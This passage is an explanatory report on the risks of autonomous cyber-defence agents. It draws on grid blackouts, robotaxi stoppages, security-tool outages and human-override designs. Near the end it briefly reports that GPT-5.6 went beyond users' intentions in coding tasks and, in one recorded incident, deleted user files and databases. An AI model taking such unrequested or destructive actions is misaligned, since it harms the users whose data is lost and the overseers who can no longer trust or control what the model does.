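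### August 2019: small generators that disconnected together

A British power cut in 2019 involved a type of protection that resembles a defence agent more closely. Small generators on the distribution grid have to disconnect if a fault separates their neighbourhood from the national grid, because they might otherwise keep a line live that repair crews believe is dead. A generator cannot measure the separation directly, so its "loss of mains" protection infers it from a sudden shift in the voltage waveform or a rapid change in frequency, either of which can have other causes.

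The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, describes the sequence of events. At 16:52:33, lightning struck a 400 kV line, and protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. The shift in voltage caused small generators supplying about 150 MW to disconnect. Voltage control at the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm became unstable, and the farm's output fell by 737 MW. At the Little Barford gas plant, the speed sensors on a steam turbine gave conflicting readings, and the control system shut the turbine down, removing another 244 MW.

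Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 MW. The frequency was falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second, the limit set in the loss-of-mains protection of many older generators. Another 350 to 430 MW of small generation disconnected, although nothing had separated it from the grid. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, but the system operator held only enough automatic reserve to cover 1,000 MW.

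The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds and began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down because of excess steam pressure, and more small generators tripped at 49 Hz. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment cut off 1.15 million customers to prevent a larger collapse. The frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes, and all customers had power again within 45 minutes.

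This last disconnection was deliberate and worked, but less efficiently than planned. It removed 892 MW of demand from the distribution grids, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, less than 40% of the intended relief. Ofgem infers that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, for reasons it had not established.

National Grid ESO (2020), the system operator, described the loss of about 500 MW of small generation as "normal and expected" after such a lightning strike, while Ofgem considered most of it unnecessary. Both views are defensible, because each generator disconnected when its protection reached the limit, but together they deepened the frequency fall that had triggered them. A misoperation rate may not count such trips, since it measures whether protection worked as intended, not whether the intended behaviour was sound. A false-positive rate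 for a defence agent has the same limitation, because the agent may correctly detect an intrusion and take a permitted action that still blacks out a town.

The railways suffered the greatest disruption. Protection shut down the power systems on 29 trains when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the rail standards set the lower operating limit at 47 Hz. Drivers could restart some of the trains, but 22 stayed locked out until a technician arrived. This turned a brief, defensible disconnection into a long disruption, and the operators cancelled 371 services and part-cancelled another 220.

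### April 2025: disconnections that raised the voltage

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single cause. Its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists factors including voltage and power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections.

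Small plants began to disconnect soon after 12:32. At 12:32:57, protection tripped a transformer near Granada that connected several renewable plants to the grid, removing about 355 MW. Large solar plants in the southwest disconnected about 20 seconds later. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without doing useful work. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. Automatic equipment then cut off customers to support the falling frequency, as in Britain, but removing demand also tends to raise the voltage. By 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed.

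The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW). Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Overvoltage can destroy a solar inverter, the device that converts a panel's output to alternating current, so disconnecting protects it. But on the day of the Iberian blackout, disconnections removed generation and sometimes voltage control from the grid when both were scarce. Many small solar inverters also tripped on overvoltage. These can face high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Operators who monitor only the transmission grid may therefore not expect them to disconnect.

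Large consumers can cause the opposite problem. In 2024, data centres in Virginia dropped about 1,500 MW of demand after equipment failed on a 230 kV line. Texas RE notes that grids had not previously lost so much demand at once in response to a fault. The event caused no serious operating problem, but NERC's next annual review counted two reductions of more than 1,000 MW in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres on the PJM grid in the eastern United States dropped 3 GW within seconds in 2026. Automatic protection that suits each data centre can thus become a risk for the grid as data centres multiply.

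### When a local disconnection could spread

A defence agent in a distribution grid could start a similar chain, but one wrong isolation would usually not be enough. The size of the disconnection matters most. Just after a sudden loss of power $\Delta P$, the frequency changes at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $E$ is the energy stored in the grid's rotating machines. For a large 50 Hz grid that stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds, an illustrative figure, the loss has to reach 1,000 MW before the frequency changes by 0.125 Hz per second. If an agent disconnects a substation that was exporting 30 MW of solar power, the rate is about 0.004 Hz per second, far too low to trip even the old British generators.

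If thirty-four such substations disconnected together, they would exceed the limit. This could happen if many utilities used the same agent and a faulty update or a shared threat report led every copy to the same wrong conclusion. A single compromised service that controls many solar inverters could have the same effect. But disconnecting the substations would hardly change the balance between supply and demand if their customers were using about as much power as the solar panels produced.

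Small grids are more fragile. On an island whose machines store 400 megawatt-seconds, losing 5 MW changes the frequency by about 0.31 Hz per second. Isolating one solar farm could trip other generators that still have the old setting.

Disconnections can also spread through overload. Many distribution lines have only one route from the substation to each customer. Opening a breaker on such a line cuts off the customers beyond it but sends no extra power elsewhere, so the failure normally stops there. But some networks automatically switch disconnected customers to a neighbouring substation. On a hot evening, the added demand could overload that substation's transformer until its protection trips as well.

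Disturbances can also spread through voltage. If an agent disconnects a factory at midday, surplus solar power may raise the voltage on the factory's line until nearby inverters trip. Losing those inverters usually lowers the voltage again, so the process tends to stop itself. But in the Iberian cascade, disconnections raised the voltage.

If an agent isolates only a substation's communications, the power keeps flowing and no chain of failures begins immediately. In 2025 Texas RE reviewed five events in which transmission operators lost control-room monitoring or control functions. The events lasted about 79 minutes on average, and Texas RE describes the year as highly reliable. A grid can therefore often survive a loss of communications, but the loss becomes dangerous if something else goes wrong before communications return, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

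### What relay engineering offers a defence agent

Engineers could coordinate cyber-defence agents partly in the way they coordinate protective relays. The agent closest to an intrusion could take the smallest useful action while agents with wider powers wait to see whether it works. Engineers could also limit how much generation or demand all the agents in a region may together disconnect within a few minutes, keeping that limit well below the grid's reserves. But relays can coordinate without exchanging messages because voltage and current indicate roughly where a fault is. Agents have no comparable measure of how far an intruder has got, so they would need to exchange messages, which an attacker might block or forge.

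Agents would also have to coordinate the return to normal operation. In 2019 two British distribution companies reconnected customers before the system operator told them to, and Ofgem concluded that this could have jeopardised the recovery. An agent that reverses its response to a false positive could make the same mistake, since restoring a large load at the wrong moment may be as harmful as disconnecting it.

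Time delays transfer less well to cyber-defence agents. Newer British settings for loss-of-mains protection require the frequency to change by 1 Hz per second for half a second, which raises the power loss needed to trigger the protection in the earlier example from 1,000 MW to 8,000 MW. The delay works for relays because many harmless disturbances end within half a second, but an intruder can use that time to send more commands. A short delay could still be useful before isolations that cut supply, because it gives the agent time to check whether other sites are about to cut supply too.

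Relay engineers also use voting, in which several devices must agree before a breaker opens. Suppose that each relay trips needlessly in 2% of disturbances that call for no trip, fails to trip in 1% of those that do, and makes its errors independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Needless trip | Failure to trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | 4% | 0.01% |
| Both of two must agree | 0.04% | 2% |
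| Any two of three must agree | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error but requires a third relay. The benefit largely disappears if all three relays have the same incorrect setting, and incorrect settings are a leading cause of misoperations. Voting among three copies of one defence agent would have the same weakness. A more promising approach is to combine network data with independent electrical measurements, for example by checking whether a suspicious command would endanger the equipment. Requiring both kinds of evidence would prevent some needless isolations, but it could also let an intruder continue exploring the network, because exploration causes no electrical change. Designers must also decide what happens when the inputs disagree. At Little Barford, disagreement between the sensors was enough to stop the turbine.

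The easiest practice to transfer to defence agents is the review after each event. Utilities examine relay operations, record misoperations by cause and plan corrections. Corrective action was complete or in progress for about 70% of the 2025 misoperations in Texas. NERC (2026) lists a somewhat similar rule for solar, wind and battery plants, effective from October 2026. For defence agents, utilities would have to record every isolation, including the correct ones, because they can't calculate an error rate from the mistakes alone. They would also need to act on the findings quickly, as the repeated misoperations in the Northeast show, and even faster if one faulty model runs at hundreds of sites.

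It would often be harder to judge whether an agent acted correctly than whether a relay did. Engineers can usually check a tripped relay's settings against a recording of the current and voltage. If an agent blocks a connection, they may be unable to tell whether the person behind it was an intruder, particularly if the agent acted before that person had done anything harmful.

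## The record of driverless vehicles that stop themselves

An automated vehicle usually protects the people around it by stopping, much as relays protect a grid by disconnecting equipment. A car without a driver has few other options when a sensor, its computer or its connection fails, and the law in some places requires it to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. A cyber-defence agent that isolated or restarted the driving computer would probably make the car stop in the same way. Cars have already stopped like this on public roads for other reasons, which gives some evidence of what a wrong or badly timed security response would do. No published account attributes any of these stops to a cyber-defence agent, although nobody has published the official cause of a mass stoppage in Wuhan, China.

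The kind of stop depends on how much of the car still works. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted failures into five degraded states, according to an investigation report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). In the two mildest states, the car could finish its shift or its current trip. In the third, it pulled over at the roadside. In the fourth, it used a backup system to slow down gradually and avoid stopping in places such as intersections. In the fifth, it had lost its main driving system and stopped quickly in its lane. Isolating the main driving computer would probably put such a car in the fifth state, so a response that removes a single device from the network could cause the most abrupt of these stops.

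### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 30 km/h, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

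The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis forms part of the report Cruise filed, traced this second movement to an error in locating the woman. The collision software calculated the point of impact from the positions of objects the car had tracked just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.

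The car had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the pull-over, because the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault, so an intrusion detector would probably have raised no alert. A defence agent that monitors only network messages poses a greater problem, because it may have no data showing that someone is lying under the car when it orders a restart or a move to the roadside.

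A fairly crude check of wheel rotation limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The check put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped three seconds later. Without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

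Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help before moving, and should not move until it knows the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that criticism of earlier driverless taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He also points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, may not be the least risky option.

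Koopman's advice is sound for a single collision, since blocking a lane for a few seconds does little harm compared with what happened. But the advice assumes a person is free to answer.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). The outage put out traffic lights and disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop in the street. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

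Waymo's cars are designed to treat an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

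Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 cars that stalled for at least two minutes. KQED's figure is more likely to count stops than cars, because Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles nationwide and one car could stall several times.

People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the city transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. They also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, so the traffic problems caused by the grid failure hindered the response to it.

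KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for its national fleet at the time of the hearing. If all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, they could handle 70 simultaneous requests in a minute but would need ten minutes to handle 700. Real requests vary in length and the staff work in shifts, so actual delays could be much longer. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

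A defence agent that refers uncertain cases to a person would face the same queue. The earlier rule for acting alone treats the waiting time as fixed, but cars further back in the queue wait longer. If a needless action does 100 units of harm and an attack does 10 units a minute, the certainty an agent needs before acting alone falls from 91% in the first car answered to 50% in the last of the 700. If a harmless event, such as a network fault, raises the estimated probability of an attack in every car, the queue lowers the threshold for acting alone just when those estimates are wrong. The rule also leaves out the extra harm of stopping a car when hundreds of others are already blocking the streets.

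During the outage, Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections with less delay, trained more hotline staff, and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. Giving the cars outage information removes some human checks to prevent stalls, which is reasonable at a dark traffic light that the car can handle by itself. Removing human checks would be harder to justify during a suspected intrusion, because the attacker may have altered the software that makes the car's decisions.

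Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the changes are enough. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per car in service. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that such fleets could cope with an earthquake. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

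### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

Large numbers of driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

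Other vehicles rear-ended several stopped cars, although police reported no injuries. In-car emergency buttons failed and the service's phone lines were busy, so some passengers called the police, according to TechNode (2026). Others had less trouble. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one who pressed the emergency button, reached customer service after about ten seconds, was told there was a network fault, then opened the door and walked away.

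Police attributed the stops to a suspected system failure. City officials promised to publish their investigation's findings, but in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk rule and made them stop where they were. This explanation fits the timing of the stops and what customer service told the passenger, but it is not an official finding.

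If the explanation is correct, defending a car by cutting its outside connection could leave it standing on an elevated road, because the car stops whenever it loses the cloud. Cutting the connection otherwise looks like one of the milder responses to an intrusion, since it shuts out a remote attacker and leaves the brakes and steering alone. An attacker could also stop cars without breaking into any of them, by jamming the mobile network or disabling the cloud service. A draft Chinese standard from June 2026 would require automated cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

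In response, the authorities suspended Apollo Go's service, stopped issuing new licences for automated vehicles and barred other companies from expanding their fleets, according to Smy. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China resumed authorisations in July. Some passengers in outlying parts of Wuhan could book rides again in August.

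### Why one wrong rule for every car is the greater danger

The Cruise collision involved one car, but *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that 950 vehicles were running the same collision software. The defect caused harm in only one of them because it needed a rare trigger, a person low on the ground in front of the car. The trigger for the San Francisco stoppages reached many cars within hours, and the one in Wuhan seems to have reached many almost simultaneously. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several things fail together for one shared reason. A wrong command sent to the whole fleet is the extreme case, because it needs no unusual event on the road.

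The number of false stops in a year can hide this difference. Take a fleet of 1,000 cars in which each car makes one false stop a year and then needs a roadside crew. If the stops are independent, there are about three a day. With ten crews, each taking half an hour to clear a car, the cars block the road for about 500 hours in total over the year. Now suppose that one wrong rule stops all 1,000 cars at once. For $N$ cars, $k$ crews and $m$ hours per car, the total blocking time is

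$$B = \frac{mN(N+k)}{2k} = \frac{0.5 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}010}{20} = 25{,}250 \text{ hours}$$

The number of false stops is the same, but they block the road for about fifty times as long, and the last car waits just over two days. A safety target expressed as false stops per car per year would not distinguish the two cases.

The disruption depends largely on whether remote staff can get the cars moving again. In San Francisco, only about 4% of the stoppages needed someone to retrieve the car. At that rate, 40 of the 1,000 cars would need a crew, and they would block the road for a total of 50 hours, compared with 20 if they had stopped on separate days. A security rule that locks the driving computer until a technician arrives is therefore far more dangerous across a fleet than one that remote staff can lift. The British trains that stayed locked out after the 2019 power cut also needed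 a technician.

Both calculations assume that crews can reach the cars. Some of the stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking other taxis, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

A fault in ordinary driving software can already affect a whole fleet. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Security rules carry an additional risk because companies want to distribute them quickly. An attacker who finds a flaw in one car can often use it against every car of the same model, so a manufacturer has good reason to send a new detection rule to all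 of them within hours. That leaves little time to discover that the rule also matches a harmless message, such as one that every car sends when the temperature drops below freezing.

Laboratory tests on single cars, such as the one on the Seat, cannot show whether a thousand cars would raise their false alarms at different times or all in the same minute.

A serious argument for keeping a fleet-wide stop command is that an attack can also reach the whole fleet. If an intruder can steer thousands of cars, stopping them all may be the least harmful choice, even though it blocks a city. A manufacturer that can never send such a command has given up its best defence against the worst kind of attack. Waymo's order to pull over and park during the power cut suggests that a central command can help if the cars can still drive. An agent could use a similar order only if it trusted the driving system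 enough to leave it and its sensors running until each car had parked.

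## Incidents in which security tools caused the outage

A faulty security rule that reaches a whole fleet within hours has a close precedent on office computers and servers. CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of intrusion and regularly receives small files describing new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the release as part of the company's regular operations. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

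The fault was a mismatch between two parts of the software. A validator checks each file before release, and an interpreter reads it on the customer's computer. The validator approved a rule that used 21 inputs, but the interpreter received only 20. When the interpreter tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of the memory that held the others. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer. According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike also lacked a test that could have exposed the problem. The defect did no harm until a file arrived that used the last input, so a long period without crashes was poor evidence that the next file would be safe.

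CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed during start-up often could not download the correction. Staff had to start many machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use that file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

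A defence agent that receives new rules in the same way as Falcon could fail in the same way, and on a grid the repair could be slower. If a utility had one crashed computer at each of 200 unstaffed substations, and each of ten crews needed two hours per site, including travel, the control room might be out of contact with the last substation for 40 hours. The Falcon incident does not show how often a defence agent would misjudge an alarm, because the crash was not a response to a real or suspected intrusion.

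### Restarts that stopped a physical process

Restarting a computer that controls a machine can do serious damage. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Industrial Control System Security within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017) describes a large engineering oven connected to an ordinary computer. When someone installed a security patch meant for standard office systems, the computer restarted and the software that controlled the oven stopped running. The temperature rose, and a fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The restart also disabled the alarm, so the fire burned for 3.5 hours before an employee discovered it.

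The patch was preventive maintenance, but an agent that restarted the computer to remove malware could have caused the same fire. The AICA design requires the agent to check the result of its action, but this would not help if the agent checked only whether the computer was back online. It could then record a success while the oven overheated.

On 7 March 2008, the second reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. According to the Washington Post (2008), the computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, which was on another network, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. The newspaper reported that the computer reset the control system's data when it restarted, and that safety systems interpreted the missing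 data as a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor. NIST gives the same explanation and says the shutdown lasted 48 hours.

The official notice from the day of the shutdown does not fit this account well. According to the US nuclear regulator's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (NRC, 2008), the water level really did fall. The reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces the water it boils into steam, and shut down when the level reached 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. The level continued down to about 60 inches below zero, still about 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. Emergency systems started at 35 inches below zero and restored the level, though operators had to take manual control of one of them because its flow was oscillating. The plant had not yet established why it lost the feedwater.

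The two accounts are compatible if the reset data led a control system to cut off the feedwater. In that case, the safety system responded correctly to a real shortage, and the error was in the ordinary controls. This sequence is an inference. If it is correct, programming the safety system to distinguish missing data from a low reading would not prevent a repeat, because another controller would already have stopped the water.

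The Hatch update was not security software, so the case is only indirect evidence about defence agents. It is most relevant to agents that isolate devices. Equipment that relies on an isolated device's data may treat the missing value as zero, keep using the last reading or shut down. The agent's designers need to know which will happen before they allow it to isolate the device.

### Firewalls that restarted or froze

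In March 2019, attackers made firewalls restart at sPower, an American renewable-energy company. The firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, carried communications between sPower's control centre and its remote sites, so each restart cut the control centre off from some sites. E&E News' *Report reveals play-by-play of first U.S. grid cyberattack* says no interruption lasted longer than five minutes and there were no blackouts. The attackers exploited a known flaw in the Cisco devices, according to National Security Archive's *Attackers trigger firewall reboot briefly interrupt power company network* (2019). sPower later installed a software update that removed the flaw.

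The attackers made firewalls restart, which a defence agent might also choose to do, so the incident roughly shows the effects of such a restart. A control room that polls its sites every 5 to 60 seconds would miss between 5 and 60 updates in a five-minute gap. The generators at sPower could tolerate this, but a gap during a storm or an emergency switching operation could matter more. An agent could also have made the incident worse by treating the first restart as proof of a break-in and disconnecting the sites, which would then have remained out of contact until a person reversed the decision.

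NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018) describes a firewall at another utility that failed without an attack and cut off communication with remote terminal units. To restore contact, staff restarted the backup firewall, then shut down a connection on the main one to force traffic onto the backup. The manufacturer had already recommended restarts as a temporary remedy, but it published the advice in a blog and technical notices, which the utility treated as less urgent than security bulletins. The utility now reviews them all with the same priority.

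The two incidents could look much alike from the control room, because in both it loses contact with remote equipment. A restart caused the interruption at sPower, but restarting was part of the fix at the other utility. An agent that sees only the missing traffic cannot tell whether to restart the firewall, so it would also need the device's logs and the manufacturer's notices.

### Scans that disturbed equipment

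Even searching a network for intruders can disrupt industrial equipment. A ping sweep, a common way to find the devices on a network, sends a short message to every address and records which ones reply. Office computers handle this easily, but NIST describes a sweep on a live SCADA network that controlled 9-foot (2.7-metre) robotic arms. During the sweep, one arm swung through 180 degrees, although its controller had been on standby. In a chip factory, a sweep meant only to list connected devices froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

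Some older controllers can fail when they receive unexpected or excessive network traffic. After a controller failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, testers found that the failed devices crashed under excessive traffic, according to NIST. At NASA, a scan for software flaws caused equipment to fail and cut contact with an Earth-observation spacecraft as it passed overhead, so data collection had to wait for the next orbit.

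A natural-gas utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours after a security test locked up its SCADA system. The utility had hired consultants to try to break into its office network, and they strayed into a part of the network connected to the SCADA system. NIST blames the consultants' carelessness. A defence agent with an incomplete map of the network could make the same mistake, and network maps are often wrong. Auditors found that some of NASA's control systems were connected to the agency's wider networks, although officials had believed they were not.

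The incidents involving the robotic arms, the wafers and the gas pipeline all come from a 2005 Sandia National Laboratories report. Newer equipment may be more robust, but industrial devices often stay in service for decades. The cases show that scans can cause harm but not how often, because NIST does not count the scans that caused none. An agent can avoid most of this risk by listening to existing traffic instead of sending its own messages, although it may then miss a device that rarely communicates.

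### Why some disruptions lasted for days

sPower's firewalls came back by themselves within minutes. Most of the longer disruptions continued until somebody found the fault and repaired it, so the time to recover depended partly on how many machines needed attention and how easily staff could reach them.

| Incident | Automatic step | Duration | Comparable action by a defence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
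| CrowdStrike update | Windows crashed and restarted repeatedly | About ten days until 99% of installations were online | Load one faulty rule into every copy of the agent |
| NASA oven | Control software stopped after a restart | 3.5 hours until an employee found the fire | Restart a computer that controls a machine |
| Hatch nuclear plant | The reactor shut down | 48 hours | Isolate a device whose data a controller needs |
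| sPower | Firewalls restarted | Up to five minutes each time | Restart a firewall |
| Gas utility | The SCADA system locked up | Four hours | Scan the network for an intruder |

The earlier rule for acting alone assigns a single cost $C$ to a needless action. These cases suggest that designers should estimate the cost for each device and not for each type of response, because a restart cost sPower a few minutes of contact but cost NASA its spacecraft hardware. They should also include the chance that the device does not recover. If a restart normally does 1 unit of harm but one in 200 leaves the device unusable and does 1,000 units of harm, the average cost is about

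$$0.995 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 1{,}000 \approx 6$$

units, six times the cost that a designer would see in a test where every restart worked. With a loss of 10 units a minute and a person who answers in 15 minutes, the probability of attack that justifies a restart without approval rises from about 0.7% to about 4%.

Rollback, which undoes an automated action and restores the earlier configuration, helps only if the machine can still receive the instruction. The crashed Windows computers often could not, and no configuration change could repair the hardware that had burned.

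### The November 2026 outages and faster patching

A run of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI was already causing such failures. They affected Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency, among others. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage, and blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. A network fault at the aviation agency stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.

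In the incident most clearly connected to security work, an internal NSA network for classified communications went offline on 17 November. The agency said it happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches the agency installed after an October warning about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. People ordered these patches, so the outage is evidence about the danger of hurried security updates, not about an agent's judgment. It also illustrates a limit of Le and Stadler's laboratory test, in which every reset took effect immediately.

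AI is an indirect cause of the rush to patch. It helped find the PHP flaws, and a security company used it to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, which led to another urgent update in November. More patches usually mean more restarts. If one restart in 1,000 fails, a utility that patches 500 devices monthly can expect six failures a year, or 26 if it patches them weekly.

Delaying a patch is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which gives them a way into any system that has not installed the patch. sPower lost contact with its sites through a known flaw. An agent that installs patches by itself would also have to choose between patching quickly and waiting, with less information than the utility has about what else is happening on the grid that day.

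### What incident records leave out

In these incidents, no autonomous cyber-defence agent caused a power cut or a crash, and no automated containment locked out a legitimate user or server. Yet the base-rate calculation suggests that wrongful lockouts should be the most common error. Many probably end with a phone call to a colleague who lifts the block, and are never reported.

An agent built on a large language model might also take an action that nobody requested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026, went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

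A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because an operator first has to notice that the agent caused the disruption. NASA's central security team, for example, could not see the agency's industrial equipment. Only 32 of the 397 entries in NASA's security database mentioned operational technology (OT) components. Auditors visited two sites that had listed no such systems and found nearly 100. All but one of the control systems they assessed also used shared logins, which did not show who had made a change. If an agent used the same login, investigators could not easily separate its actions from an engineer's.

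An operator may also classify the event by its physical effect. The official notice about Hatch attributes the shutdown to a loss of feedwater and does not mention a computer or an update, so anyone searching such notices for software failures would have missed it. A distribution company might likewise record a wrongful isolation as a communications fault, particularly if the agent's logs were overwritten before anyone suspected the agent.

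Even a recognised event may stay out of public view. E&E News calls the attack on sPower the first disruptive "cyber event" on record for the US power grid, but earlier ones may have gone unrecorded. NERC published the lessons from the attack without naming sPower, which was identified through documents the government released in response to a request. There may be no such documents for incidents at companies that have no duty to report them.

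Lists compiled from the news are also biased toward events that people describe publicly. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, relies on a press article to classify the event. Journalists can write about lost files when angry developers describe them online, but they are less likely to learn that an agent blocked a maintenance laptop at a substation for twenty minutes. They are also unlikely to hear about an agent that correctly stopped an attack before it did any damage, so news coverage can understate both the harms and the benefits of these systems.

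If wrongful outages caused by agents occurred at random and every one became public, a public record containing none would give 95% confidence that the expected number over the period was below about three. If only one in ten became public, this under-reporting would raise the limit to about 30. Converting either limit into a risk per site would also require knowing how many agents were running and how long each could act without approval.

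## Studies of whether people can step in in time

How long an agent can act without approval depends on the kind of human override its designers chose. If the agent needs prior approval, it proposes a response and waits until a person agrees. If people have a veto, it announces the response, waits for a set period and goes ahead unless somebody stops it. If people supervise the agent and can reverse what it does, it acts at once and a person can undo the action later.

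The practical difference appears when nobody answers. An agent that needs approval then does nothing, and the attack continues. An agent that allows a veto acts after the delay, whether or not anyone has read its announcement. The three kinds also give people different deadlines:

| Override | The person must finish before | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The attack does harm | How strong the evidence is, what the equipment is doing and what the response would disconnect |
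| Veto | The waiting period ends | The same, in a form that a person can judge within the period |
| Power to reverse | The agent's action does permanent harm | What the agent changed, whether the intruder is gone and whether it is safe to restore the old state |

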